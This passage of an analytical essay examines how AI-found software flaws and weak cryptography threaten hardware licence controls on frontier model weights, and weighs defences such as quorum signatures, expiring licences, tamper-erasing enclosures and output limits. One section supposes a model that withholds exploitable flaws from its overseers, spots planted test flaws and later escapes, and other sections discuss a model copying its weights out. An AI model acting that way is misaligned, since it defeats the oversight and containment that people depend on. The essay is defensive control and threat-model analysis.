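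A flaw counts towards *a* only if the attacker can use it. Mythos Preview found many memory errors in the Linux kernel that someone could trigger from another machine. After several thousand scans, it could not exploit any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did build exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. It also found a way for a virtual machine to write into its host's memory, but could not turn this into a working attack.

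*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at NIST and two universities, concludes that AI agents can find and confirm flaws in real software without human help, and are right about as often as an expert. By October 2026 this was also true of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The survey has not yet been peer reviewed, and it relied heavily on AI agents to read and score its sources, though two of its authors checked every step in the final results.

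### Whether two searchers find the same flaws

If attackers rarely find the flaws that defenders find, slow repairs do little harm. The best-known evidence that they rarely do is a 2017 RAND Corporation study of a private collection of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that someone else discovered 5.7% of them within a year, and under 1% within 90 days. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average. According to RAND's own slides in Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), changing the period can greatly change the rediscovery rate.

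A 5.7% chance per year is a rate of about 0.005 per month. If *a* has that value and *d* and *T* are unchanged, the attacker's chance is 1% for one flaw and 18% for at least one of twenty. A company facing those odds could be fairly relaxed.

They now look out of date. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, says that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program he works on, are reported more than once. Lang (2026), of Red Hat's cryptography team, reports that independent groups using language models find the same flaw while it is still secret. In October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and someone tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date.

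Bagnall doesn't say how far apart the reports were. If a third of flaws were found again within three months, the rediscovery rate would be about 0.14 a month, close to the 0.1 assumed above and nearly thirty times RAND's figure. Both this rate and RAND's measure discovery by everyone else combined, most of whom are not attackers, so one director's rate would be lower. Still, a company can no longer assume that nobody else knows about a flaw it has found.

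Defenders also benefit when different searchers keep finding the same flaws, because each repair is then more likely to remove one that an attacker would have used. The low collision rate that RAND reported made repairs less urgent, but it meant that finding and repairing flaws did little to reduce an attacker's stock of them.

### Sparse or dense flaws

Defenders can also use collisions to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams search the same program separately and each finds 12 flaws, 9 of them the same. Each team found three-quarters of the other's flaws, so the program probably has about 16 flaws, one of which both teams missed. If only 2 flaws were the same, the estimate would be about 72, with 50 still unfound.

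A head start helps much less in the second kind of program. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* gives 6,000 flaws as an example of a dense stock, in which fixing one makes no visible difference. In the model above, six months of search would leave 15 of the 6,000, and the attacker's chance of getting at least one would be 93% instead of 1%. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find bugs, adds that people long treated flaws as sparse because their tools found them slowly.

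Current evidence suggests that flaws in large programs are dense. The main public catalogue listed 39,638 security holes in the first ten months of 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Lbath and colleagues found that, where they could date the code, severe bugs at least ten years old were turning up 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025, with no sign of running out. Older research on whether flaws run out is mixed. One study found a decline in flaws in OpenBSD after years of audits, and another found no clear decline in mature software.

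Firefox is a particularly worrying case because Mozilla, its developer, had just searched it with a good model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. A clean result from one model may therefore be weak evidence of what the next one will find.

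Saarinen's argument that attackers will run out of flaws is much more plausible for a licence checker than for a browser, because the checker is thousands of times smaller and changes far less often. The company should probably assume that flaws are dense in the program that serves the model to users until two separate searches keep finding the same ones.

### False alarms

Defenders have to check every report before they change working code, so false alarms reduce *d*. Published figures vary enormously.

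Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its search for flaws in open-source software. By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its findings and judged 94.2% of them real. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the findings judged real include duplicates and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, tried several models on its own products and saw about 30% false alarms, though the share fell as the models learned more about those products (Axios, *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*). The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos Preview and confirmed one as a security flaw.

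Much of the difference comes from what each organization counted. Anthropic has another copy of the model filter the findings before people see them, and sends the most serious ones for review first. Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in April, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* on Schneier on Security, that outsiders could not judge the model without knowing its false-alarm rate before filtering. The code being searched also matters, because experts had already removed most of the easy flaws from curl.

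Exaggerated severity ratings also waste time. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security firm VulnCheck, found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% of them those ratings. A team that trusted the model's ratings would often fix less serious flaws before more serious ones.

A wrong diagnosis can be worse than an exaggerated one. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models 265 real code changes, each containing a known flaw. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the model had reported a problem in a file that held the flaw but explained the problem wrongly. A programmer who fixed the problem described might believe the code was safe.

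A false alarm harms the director less, because she can just try the attack. If it fails, she loses some computing time and perhaps leaves an entry in a log.

### From a report to a repaired machine

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to its model Mythos Preview, shows that defenders can find flaws much faster than they fix them. Anthropic has also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, most of which depend on volunteers. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

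By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds, and maintainers had fixed 629 of them, about 12%. Roughly half of the reports had gone out since late August, so many were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get. Many more findings had not reached a maintainer. There were about 21,000 of these in May, which VulnCheck calculated would take about 2.4 years to clear. By November there were nearly 33,000, although some will turn out to be false.

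Some people distrust these figures. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the small number of patches odd and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. Garrity later found that the dashboard counted 421 fixed flaws while the detailed ledger behind it listed 202. Anthropic lowered some of its totals in November because many of its reports described the same bugs.

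Whether a flaw gets fixed depends heavily on how it is reported to the code's owner. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports that outsiders sent in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of those from programmes that select their reports carefully. The rate for bulk reports was just as low before language models existed. Companies can fix their own code faster. Anthropic says customers used one of its public models to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mainly because they didn't have to persuade anyone else.

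This favours a company that writes its own licence checker over one that relies on other people's software. Since 2016, the yearly median time from report to released fix at the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes flaws on to vendors, has been between 96 and 119 days. If the fix takes another week or two to reach the machines, *T* is about four months, and the attacker's chance for one flaw rises from 18% to 39%. The manufacturers' part of the repair to AMD's microcode took at least as long.

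The simple model leaves out that publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, which makes slow installation more dangerous. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and built working attacks for more than half of them. It built other exploits in only hours. Bagnall therefore wants everyone to install a fix at the same time, even if secrecy beforehand is no longer much use.

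Suppose a fix takes a month to prepare in secret and another week to install after it is published, and that an attacker who can study the fix needs three days on average to exploit the flaw. The attacker then has a 92% chance of being able to exploit the flaw before it is fixed, compared with 18% if the company installs the fix everywhere before anyone outside can see it. A company can install fixes privately for its own programs, but usually not when a chip maker or an open-source project has published the fix.

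### What attackers have done so far

As far as public records show, attackers have not yet exploited most of these flaws. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports a count by VulnCheck that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI in the first half of 2026. That is 1.3%, roughly the rate for all flaws.

Evidence is mixed on whether attacks now come sooner. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first attack fell from 120 days to 80 in a year. Lbath and colleagues found no change in the American government's catalogue of exploited flaws, where the median has been two to five days since 2022. But they counted only flaws that entered the catalogue within 90 days, so they would miss a shift from very late attacks to moderately late ones.

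We can learn little about the director from either record, because both rely on somebody noticing an attack, and she needs a flaw to work only once, against one company.

Google's threat-intelligence group found a zero-day exploit that a criminal gang had probably built with AI, and helped the maker of the affected program disclose the flaw before the gang could carry out a planned mass attack. The program was a popular open-source tool for managing computers. The exploit let anyone with a valid username and password skip the second login check. According to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, a programmer had written in an assumption about whom to trust that contradicted the program's own rules.

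Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. This is reasonable evidence but not proof, and it doesn't show how much of the search a model did. The flaw is the kind the director would want, because she also has a valid account and needs to get past a further check. Memory tagging and shadow stacks would not have stopped it, since the program ran as written.

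### When both sides have the same model

The director may be searching with the same model as the company. If the model speeds up searching but not repairs, it favours the attacker even when both sides have it. Suppose it makes both sides search ten times faster, so that *a* = 1 and *d* = 10 a month. The defenders still find the flaw first 91% of the time, but the attacker now has a 63% chance of finding it during a one-month repair. Her overall chance of finding it before it is repaired rises from 18% to 67%. To get back to 18%, the company would have to cut its repair time from a month to three days.

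The company has some advantages because its engineers can give the model the source code, the design documents and a large computing budget, while the director may have to work from the outside. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of flaws announced by software owners rose 2.8 times in 2026, compared with 1.6 times for those announced by third parties. They suggest that owners have gained more from AI searches so far. The company's advantage is smaller when the code is public or when the director can read it at work.

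Attackers and defenders who use the same model also share its blind spots, which can help the defenders. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the best four models each found about three-quarters of the 265 flaws. If their mistakes had been independent, only about one flaw would have been missed by all four, and the other four models would probably have caught it. In fact, all eight models missed the same 23 flaws. If the company has searched thoroughly with a model, a director who relies on the same model will probably find few new flaws.

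An attacker can use a different model to find flaws that the defender's model missed. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether cheaper models can rediscover flaws that AI systems had found in real software. It reports that repeated searches find more flaws, and that spreading the same number of searches over several models finds still more, because the models don't all miss the same ones. A company that checks its controls only with its own model therefore misses some flaws that a competitor's model could find. The attacker could also wait for a better model, as the Firefox case suggests.

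### Staged access

A developer can give a new model to defenders first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview because it expected such models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, but thought the transition might be rough.

A few months can be enough if the defenders are quick. With twenty flaws and *d* = 1, four months of search followed by prompt repairs leaves the attacker a 6% chance of success. If *d* is 0.2, nine flaws remain after the same four months, and the attacker's chance is 98%. The Glasswing figures suggest that some large software companies are closer to the first case and many open-source projects are closer to the second.

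The head start is also short. Four months after Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview, another developer released the open-weight model GLM 5.3. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 built complete browser exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Across twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models match the scores of closed models about eight months later. Lbath and colleagues conclude that restricting the best models delays the spread of their abilities by only months.

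Schneier and Lie add that the early partners mostly make popular software, which is also the software models know best from their training. They expect models to do worse on unusual code, such as older embedded systems, unless an expert guides them. A licence checker for a new kind of chip would also be unusual code, so its makers could not count on a general programme to search it for flaws.

Staged access also does not protect against the director if she is in the first stage. The company has a head start on her only if it searches its own controls for flaws before letting directors and staff use the model. This would delay the product by weeks or months, and a company in a close race may not accept that.

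### Restricted functions and refusals

A developer can also release a model to everyone but limit its use for finding and exploiting flaws. The model may refuse requests for such work, or a separate filter may block them. Because these limits would also slow defenders, Anthropic lifts some of them for security professionals whose identity and purpose it has checked.

A layer of defence can be useful even if it often fails. Suppose refusals make the director's search ten times slower, so that *a* = 0.01, and the other numbers stay the same. Her chance then falls from 18% to 2% for one flaw, and from 98% to 33% for twenty.

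The gain disappears if she can switch to another model. If an unrestricted model is half as good at finding the flaws, she can use it to search at a rate of at least 0.05 no matter what the guarded model refuses, and her chance of getting at least one of twenty flaws is 86%. She can pay for access to such a model or download one, possibly the same open-weight model the company uses for its own checks. Refusals therefore matter most while the guarded model is much better than every alternative, which is also when a company has the most reason to guard it.

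Identity checks help less against an insider than against a stranger. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for access controls on models as weak, because developers have introduced identity checks but nobody has measured their effect on misuse. Criminals and state-linked groups also use scripts to open premium accounts in bulk. The director doesn't need a false identity, because she can say she is testing her own company's security, and an honest request would look the same. But if she has to ask for unrestricted use under her own name, the company gets a record that a colleague can question.

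In May Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing models like Mythos Preview. A model's refusals may delay its theft, but a thief who has the model can train it to stop refusing.

### When the searcher is the suspect

The model a company fears may also be its best tool for finding flaws, a problem the director doesn't pose. In 2026, models being tested at several laboratories reached systems outside the permitted scope, so defenders have some reason to plan for a model that works against them.

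If the model searches honestly, it learns of each flaw as soon as the defenders do. The attacker in the equation no longer needs time to search during the repair, because she already has the flaw. This does no harm before deployment, since the company can repair everything before giving the model anything to attack. Once the system is running, every unrepaired flaw is available to any copy of the model that can see the findings. The list of open flaws is just as useful to the director, who might find stealing it easier than repeating the search.

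If the model searches dishonestly, it can leave out the flaws it might want to use later. Six months of search would remove nearly all the others, so the company's figures would look good even though the unreported flaws remained. The model would not have to lie often, because a single usable flaw could be enough to break the controls.

Such omissions would be hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. The best model in the test by Yang and colleagues missed more than a fifth of the flaws, and nothing suggested that it was hiding them. If a model normally finds 78% of flaws and conceals one in twenty of those, its score drops to about 74%, a difference too small to notice in a short test. The company could plant flaws in its own code to see whether the model reports them, but a capable model might recognize a planted flaw or report everything except the few flaws that would help it escape.

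A second model from another developer is a better check, especially if neither model can see the other's findings. If it finds a serious flaw that the first did not report, the company can fix the flaw without deciding whether the first model hid it. The two models still share blind spots, though, and might have similar reasons to withhold flaws. Human experts have different blind spots, but they search much more slowly and have trouble finding the kinds of flaws that survived decades of review.

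The company can rely on a suspect model more safely when it asks for something people can check, such as a proof, or a working demonstration of a flaw, which people can run. The company has no comparable way to check a report that no flaws remain.

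## Designing controls for an opponent who can use the model

Designers have to plan for flaws that every search has missed. They can require an attacker to break several things at once, limit how long a break stays useful, shrink the part that must have no flaws, or make tampering destroy what the attacker wants. Most of these safeguards help more against a director who wants a licence than against one who wants the weights.

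### Hybrid schemes and replaceable algorithms

A hybrid scheme combines two or more cryptographic schemes so that an attacker must break all of them. After assessing the lattice attack, the Cryptography Incident Review Group encouraged hybrids built on different mathematical foundations. For encryption, the key-release service and the chip use each scheme to agree on a secret, then hash the two secrets together to make the final key. For signatures, the chip accepts a licence only if both signatures are valid. If a designer lets the chip accept either signature alone, perhaps to support older machines, the director only has to break the weaker scheme.

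The second scheme can add little data. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) gives the size of a key exchange as 2,272 bytes with ML-KEM-768 and 64 bytes with the older X25519, so using both adds less than 3% to the size of ML-KEM-768 alone. But a large quantum computer would break X25519, so if someone also found a practical quantum attack on ML-KEM, the pair would offer no protection. A company worried about that needs a second scheme that also resists quantum computers, such as Classic McEliece or FrodoKEM. The review group wants standards bodies to approve more such alternatives, even less efficient ones.

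A hybrid of two encryption schemes helps most against an opponent who records encrypted messages to break later. The director can store the message that carries the weights key and wait years for an attack on a single scheme, but with a hybrid she has to wait for attacks on both. A hybrid helps less against the model, which already runs beside the decrypted weights.

The review group and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also want systems whose owners can replace an algorithm quickly. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, American agencies have until the end of 2030 to give their most important systems quantum-resistant key exchange, until the end of 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 for everything else. Replacement can take this long partly because many applications and devices come with their own cryptography, which owners must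 update piece by piece. A company with one licence format and a few thousand identical chips should be able to replace an algorithm faster.

Making a chip's cryptography harder to tamper with can also make it harder to replace. Petrie wires the public key into the silicon so that nobody, including the company, can change it, even after a break. Ansari notes a similar limit in enclaves, where the owner may need new hardware if an algorithm built into the chip becomes obsolete. Designers can put the algorithm in firmware, which needs a safe way to install updates, or build several algorithms into the chip from the start. Neither option protects encrypted weights that somebody has already copied.

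### Signatures that need only a hash function

The Block reports that after the lattice results, the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake invited other blockchains to skip lattice signatures and use ones that depend only on hash functions. The simplest version signs one bit at a time. The signer picks two random secrets, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes their hashes. To sign a 0, she reveals the first secret, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. A forger would have to reverse the hash function. These signatures therefore don't need a trapdoor and would still work in Minicrypt.

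To sign a 256-bit fingerprint, the signer needs 256 such pairs and reveals 256 secrets of 32 bytes each. The signature is therefore 8,192 bytes, about 15 times the size of HAWK's. Each set of secrets is safe for only one signature, because a forger could combine the secrets revealed by two signatures to sign another message. Newer versions are more efficient, but their signatures are still large.

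This method works well with secret sharing. A dealer can split each secret among the five directors, and any three can then pool their shares of only the 256 secrets that a licence requires. One licence a day for five years would need about 30 megabytes of shares per director. But the dealer briefly knows every secret, and the directors must never use the same set of secrets for two licences.

Petrie and Aarne's design for approving updates needs no dealer. The device stores a list of authorized people and their public keys, and counts valid signatures until it has enough. It ignores a second signature from the same person, so our director can't sign three times. Counting makes approvals longer, and the company must be able to change the list when a director leaves, but nobody has to rely on the less-tested threshold software that caused trouble in CIRCL.

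Under either arrangement, the director and a model seeking a wider licence have almost no mathematical way to forge a licence unless the hash function fails. Neither arrangement affects the director's chances of finding a bug.

### Licences that run out

Short-lived licences limit what an attacker gains from a single mistake. If the director tricks two colleagues into signing a one-day licence, she gets a day of full command instead of a year. If she steals enough shares of the signing key to reconstruct it, expiry doesn't help, because she can keep issuing new licences. Expiry also doesn't stop anyone from running a copy of the weights on chips without locks.

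Petrie's calculations assume two licences per block per day, though he recommends making each licence valid for several days in case the network fails. Three directors won't sign by hand every day for years. They would probably let a server sign for them, and the director could then attack the server instead of persuading two colleagues. The company could automate licences for ordinary use and require the directors to sign in person each short licence for full command. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out what such a system should do when a signatory doesn't respond.

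How time is measured also matters. Petrie's allowance falls with each operation, so a licensed chip that is on but idle keeps its allowance. Petrie and Aarne see a similar danger that an operator could secretly save up usage, and they suggest requiring usage reports.

A licence that expires stops the model even if nobody notices anything wrong, but renewing it opens a channel to the outside. Petrie and Aarne propose sending licences through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. This wouldn't work with Petrie's off-switch, because each chip must first send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces. He acknowledges that this may worry operators of isolated data centres. If 1,000 chips renewed twice a day, leaking 140 gigabytes of weights through the channel would take 19 years, but a 32-byte key could leak in one renewal.

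### A small core and the problem of updating it

A smaller trusted computing base is easier to prove correct. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be simple and open, so that outsiders can compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, though one compromised processor might then make the chip easier to sabotage.

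They also want it to do demanding work, such as rechecking the output of one of the 192 computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. More elaborate rules need more code, which means more flaws. A tiny core can check that three directors signed, but it can't detect whether someone is retraining the model.

The core can treat more of the surrounding equipment as untrusted if it encrypts everything that leaves it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the link to the host would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of an H100's capacity, compared with 3% for links between chips and 11% for all traffic to memory. They think developers could ordinarily tolerate a rise in total costs of roughly 1–2%, or 5% if regulation required it.

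Even a small core may need repair, and if it can't be updated, a flaw lasts as long as the chip. But anyone who can install an update can also install a licence checker that accepts everything. Petrie and Aarne would require several parties to sign each update, though those parties could then block a repair by refusing to sign.

| Signatures required from five directors | Directors needed to subvert the control | Directors needed to block a repair |
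|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring three signatures to approve a change seems best for this board. If two were enough, the director and one accomplice could get around the rule that full command takes three. If all five were required, the director could block the repair of a flaw she was using. Petrie and Aarne would let minor changes pass with fewer signatures. But they also allow updates that change the approval rules, and those should need at least as many signatures as any other change.

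People can sign code without understanding it. If the guarded model wrote the repair, three honest directors could approve a flaw it had planted. They should at least insist on proof that the code meets a specification the model could not change. Secret approvals are also hard to detect. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves someone signed an update, but proving that nobody signed one would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key.

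Petrie and colleagues propose making a chip stop working unless its owner regularly installs an update, for example every three months. This prevents an owner from leaving an old flaw unpatched indefinitely, but it also lets whoever controls the updates stop the chips. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider a basic version, with reduced performance, that nobody could revoke. They concede that nobody could patch a vulnerability in this version without the users' cooperation. A director who found such a flaw could keep using it for the life of the chip.

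### Thousands of blocks and one common flaw

Petrie's off-switch makes physical attacks laborious because each chip has thousands of blocks. But 10,000 copies of the same faulty signature check would all accept the same kind of forgery, so he suggests mixing designs. Some blocks would use other public-key algorithms, some would count licences instead of relying on random numbers, and some would share a secret AES key with the authorizer.

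Another type uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years, an attacker who had recorded every licence might know half the bits, leaving about 25 of any 50 to guess. Petrie calculates that this would take 2^25 guesses, or about a year at one guess per second.

This is too optimistic if the attacker can ask for a new random selection each time, because some selections will contain mostly known bits. Each attempt then has a (3/4)^50 chance of success, or about one in 1.8 million, so a correct guess would take about 20 days on average. Doubling both the number of stored bits and the number in each licence would raise the average to around 100,000 years.

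Petrie says in one place that an attacker must defeat every block and in another that defeating most would be enough. If defeating most is enough, no single design should control more than half of the blocks.

Petrie acknowledges that the off-switch needs substantial help from chip makers, that outsiders could trust it only after investigating its design and manufacture in detail, and that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room to protect against side channels and voltage attacks.

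A bigger problem for the five directors is that the basic licence only turns a chip on or off. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or workloads to future work. Without them, any chip licensed for ordinary service can also run the model under full command.

Diversity helps only if the designs don't fail together. Suppose each of two schemes has a 5% chance of being broken during the chip's life. If the two are independent, the chance that both are broken is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Now suppose that two of each scheme's five percentage points come from a single mathematical advance that would break both. Separate attacks account for the other three points and have only about a 0.1% chance of breaking both schemes, so the total chance is about 2.1%.

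| Arrangement | Chance that every scheme falls |
|---|---|
| One scheme | 5% |
| Two independent schemes | 0.25% |
| Two schemes, with a 2% chance of a common break | 2.1% |
| Three schemes, with a 2% chance of a common break | 2.0% |
| Two schemes, with a 0.2% chance of a common break | 0.4% |

A third scheme adds almost nothing if the same advance would break it too. Choosing schemes with less in common helps far more.

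There is some evidence of common weaknesses. The usual version of Gentry's homomorphic encryption scheme shares ML-KEM's structure and falls to a quantum attack. The scheme was well known, and Gentry's paper has more than 14,000 citations, according to the cr.yp.to blog. The Cryptography Incident Review Group also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These attacks run in slightly less than exponential time and need no quantum computer. The refutation, a result about logic problems, was applied to lattices within about five weeks.

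A strong model could also make layers fail together even if they share no flaw, because it can attack all of them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the director's model is ordinary and breaks any given layer 1% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is exceptional and breaks any given layer 41% of the time. Each layer has a 5% chance of failing overall, but any two layers fail together 1.7% of the time, nearly seven times as often as if their failures were independent.

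Claude Mythos Preview has attacked signature schemes, ciphers, cryptographic libraries and operating systems. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used GPT-5.6, another developer's model, to attack the signature scheme HAWK by a different mathematical route. Still, Mythos Preview did far less damage to AES than to HAWK, and there is no public evidence that it has found flaws in silicon. Nobody seems to have measured how often the same model can break several layers of control, so designers shouldn't trust an estimate of overall risk that simply multiplies together each layer's small chance of failure.

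They can choose layers that require different things from an attacker, such as enough secret shares at one layer and physical access at another.

### Enclosures that erase secrets, and inspectors

The flexHEG enclosure would surround the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor with sensors, such as a conducting mesh whose electrical properties change if someone cuts it. If the sensors detected an intrusion, the device would erase its keys. It could also disable itself permanently, for example by sending excessive voltage through the chip. A battery would keep the sensors working if someone disconnected the power.

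A tamper-responsive enclosure would make the memory-bus attacks much harder, since the director would have to breach it to reach the memory. It wouldn't protect against a model attacking through software. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely and destroy the chips. But the sensors also detect unusual heat, so designers would need to check that a model couldn't set them off with its own workload.

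Cooling and repairs are the main practical obstacles to sealing AI chips in an enclosure. A modern AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, and any opening that lets heat out may also let tools in. Petrie and Aarne cite a training run on 16,000 chips that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If technicians can't open an enclosure, the company needs spare chips inside it or has to replace the whole unit.

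Petrie and Aarne say that, judging by the public literature, the best current enclosures are very difficult to get past, but that states can probably do it. They can't estimate what each additional device would cost a state to break. When they wrote, only four devices on sale had the highest security rating, and none was an AI accelerator.

A simpler enclosure only shows that someone has opened it. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now but too labour-intensive to provide continuous coverage. Inspectors can check a random sample, which works well when many chips have been tampered with. If someone has tampered with 1,000 of 10,000 chips, inspecting 50 has a 99.5% chance of revealing it. If the director has tampered with only one, the chance is 0.5%.

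### Which opponents the controls stop

Ansari's three kinds of attacker differ in what they can do to a chip. The director and the model don't fit into any of them.

| Opponent | Likely method | What good controls can do |
|---|---|---|
| Firm avoiding fees or reports | Weak firmware or a faulty licence check | Stop most attempts |
| Well-funded group | Power measurements or voltage attacks | Make unlocking many chips too expensive |
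| State | Circuit editing or a factory backdoor | Leave evidence that inspectors may find |
| Director with the model's help | A software flaw, one opened server or a deceived colleague | Stop some methods and reveal others |
| Model acting alone | A software flaw it can reach from inside | Stop it if the core is sound and its channels are narrow |

Ansari's price argument works for a firm because paying the fee or filing the report is cheaper than breaking the control. The director has no cheaper option, since no fee would buy her sole command of the model. If she thinks that command is worth billions, a control that costs a million dollars to defeat won't deter her, and she needs to succeed only once.

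### The five directors again

If the company adopts all these safeguards, including the task-specific licences that Petrie leaves to future work, the director can still try everything she could before, but she is less likely to succeed.

| Her method | Most useful safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Break the signature algorithm | Hash-based signatures or a hybrid | She must break a hash function or two different schemes |
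| Reuse a licence or stretch its terms | Nonces and licences for one model and task | The chip refuses, if the designers specified the rule correctly |
| Exploit the licence checker | A small core with checked proofs | Few, if any, usable bugs remain |
| Install altered firmware | Three signatures on every update | She needs two colleagues |
| Open a server | An enclosure that erases keys | A failed attempt destroys the keys and leaves evidence |
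| Deceive colleagues or an administrator | Short licences and a quorum for releasing keys | She must deceive more people and gains less time |
| Exploit the program behind her account | Limits on outgoing data | She can still misuse the model, but copying it takes much longer |

The company is weakest in the last row, where proofs are hardest to get. At one gigabit a second, copying 140 gigabytes takes about 19 minutes. If trusted hardware limited the server's output to one gigabyte a day, the same copy would take 140 days. Petrie and Aarne's protocol lets an outside authority set such limits on links between devices.

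A gigabyte a day is enough for around 250 million word fragments of ordinary text, so the limit needn't disrupt a modest chat service. It would also slow any attempt by the model to copy itself out. But it wouldn't stop the director from using the bug to run the model without restrictions on the company's own server. Regularly restarting the server from approved software would end that run, although she could exploit the same bug again.

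### When detection comes too late

Detection deters someone only if others can still respond before the gain becomes decisive. Petrie and colleagues make this condition explicit for a treaty between states. In their simple model, states keep to the agreement if three things hold:

- quick detection limits a cheating state's chance of winning the race to 75%
- the states see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe in an uncoordinated race
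- they value winning at less than 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

These thresholds roughly fit a short calculation. If the existing balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0, then cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01, almost the same as staying in the agreement. If detection came so late that the cheater was certain to win unless catastrophe struck, cheating would be worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35.

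The director may have much more to gain. Suppose she values full command at 100 times what she would lose if her colleagues caught her in time. She is deterred only if she thinks the chance of being caught in time is above 99%. Discovery a month later doesn't count toward that chance if she already controls the model and her colleagues can no longer stop her.

The model also makes a director who breaks the rules harder to catch, because it can replace accomplices. Petrie and Aarne expect a company breaking domestic rules to involve only a few trusted employees, because anyone else might report it. They cite Volkswagen's emissions cheating, which involved dozens of people. If the director gets her technical help from a model, fewer people can report her, although the company may still have logs of her questions.

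Deterrence is even less certain for the model itself. It has no job or liberty to lose, and a threat to shut it down or retrain it may do little to deter it if it expects that anyway. Detection can still help the company contain a leak. If the company notices the leak within a day and the one-gigabyte limit has held, less than 1% of the weights will have left.

Someone must also have the authority to stop the model. Under the rule that any three directors can renew a licence, the model stops only if at least three refuse. The company could instead let any one director halt the model and require three to restart it. A director could abuse this power to interrupt the service, but not to gain command of the model. But the board can't stop a full copy once it is running on chips without these controls.
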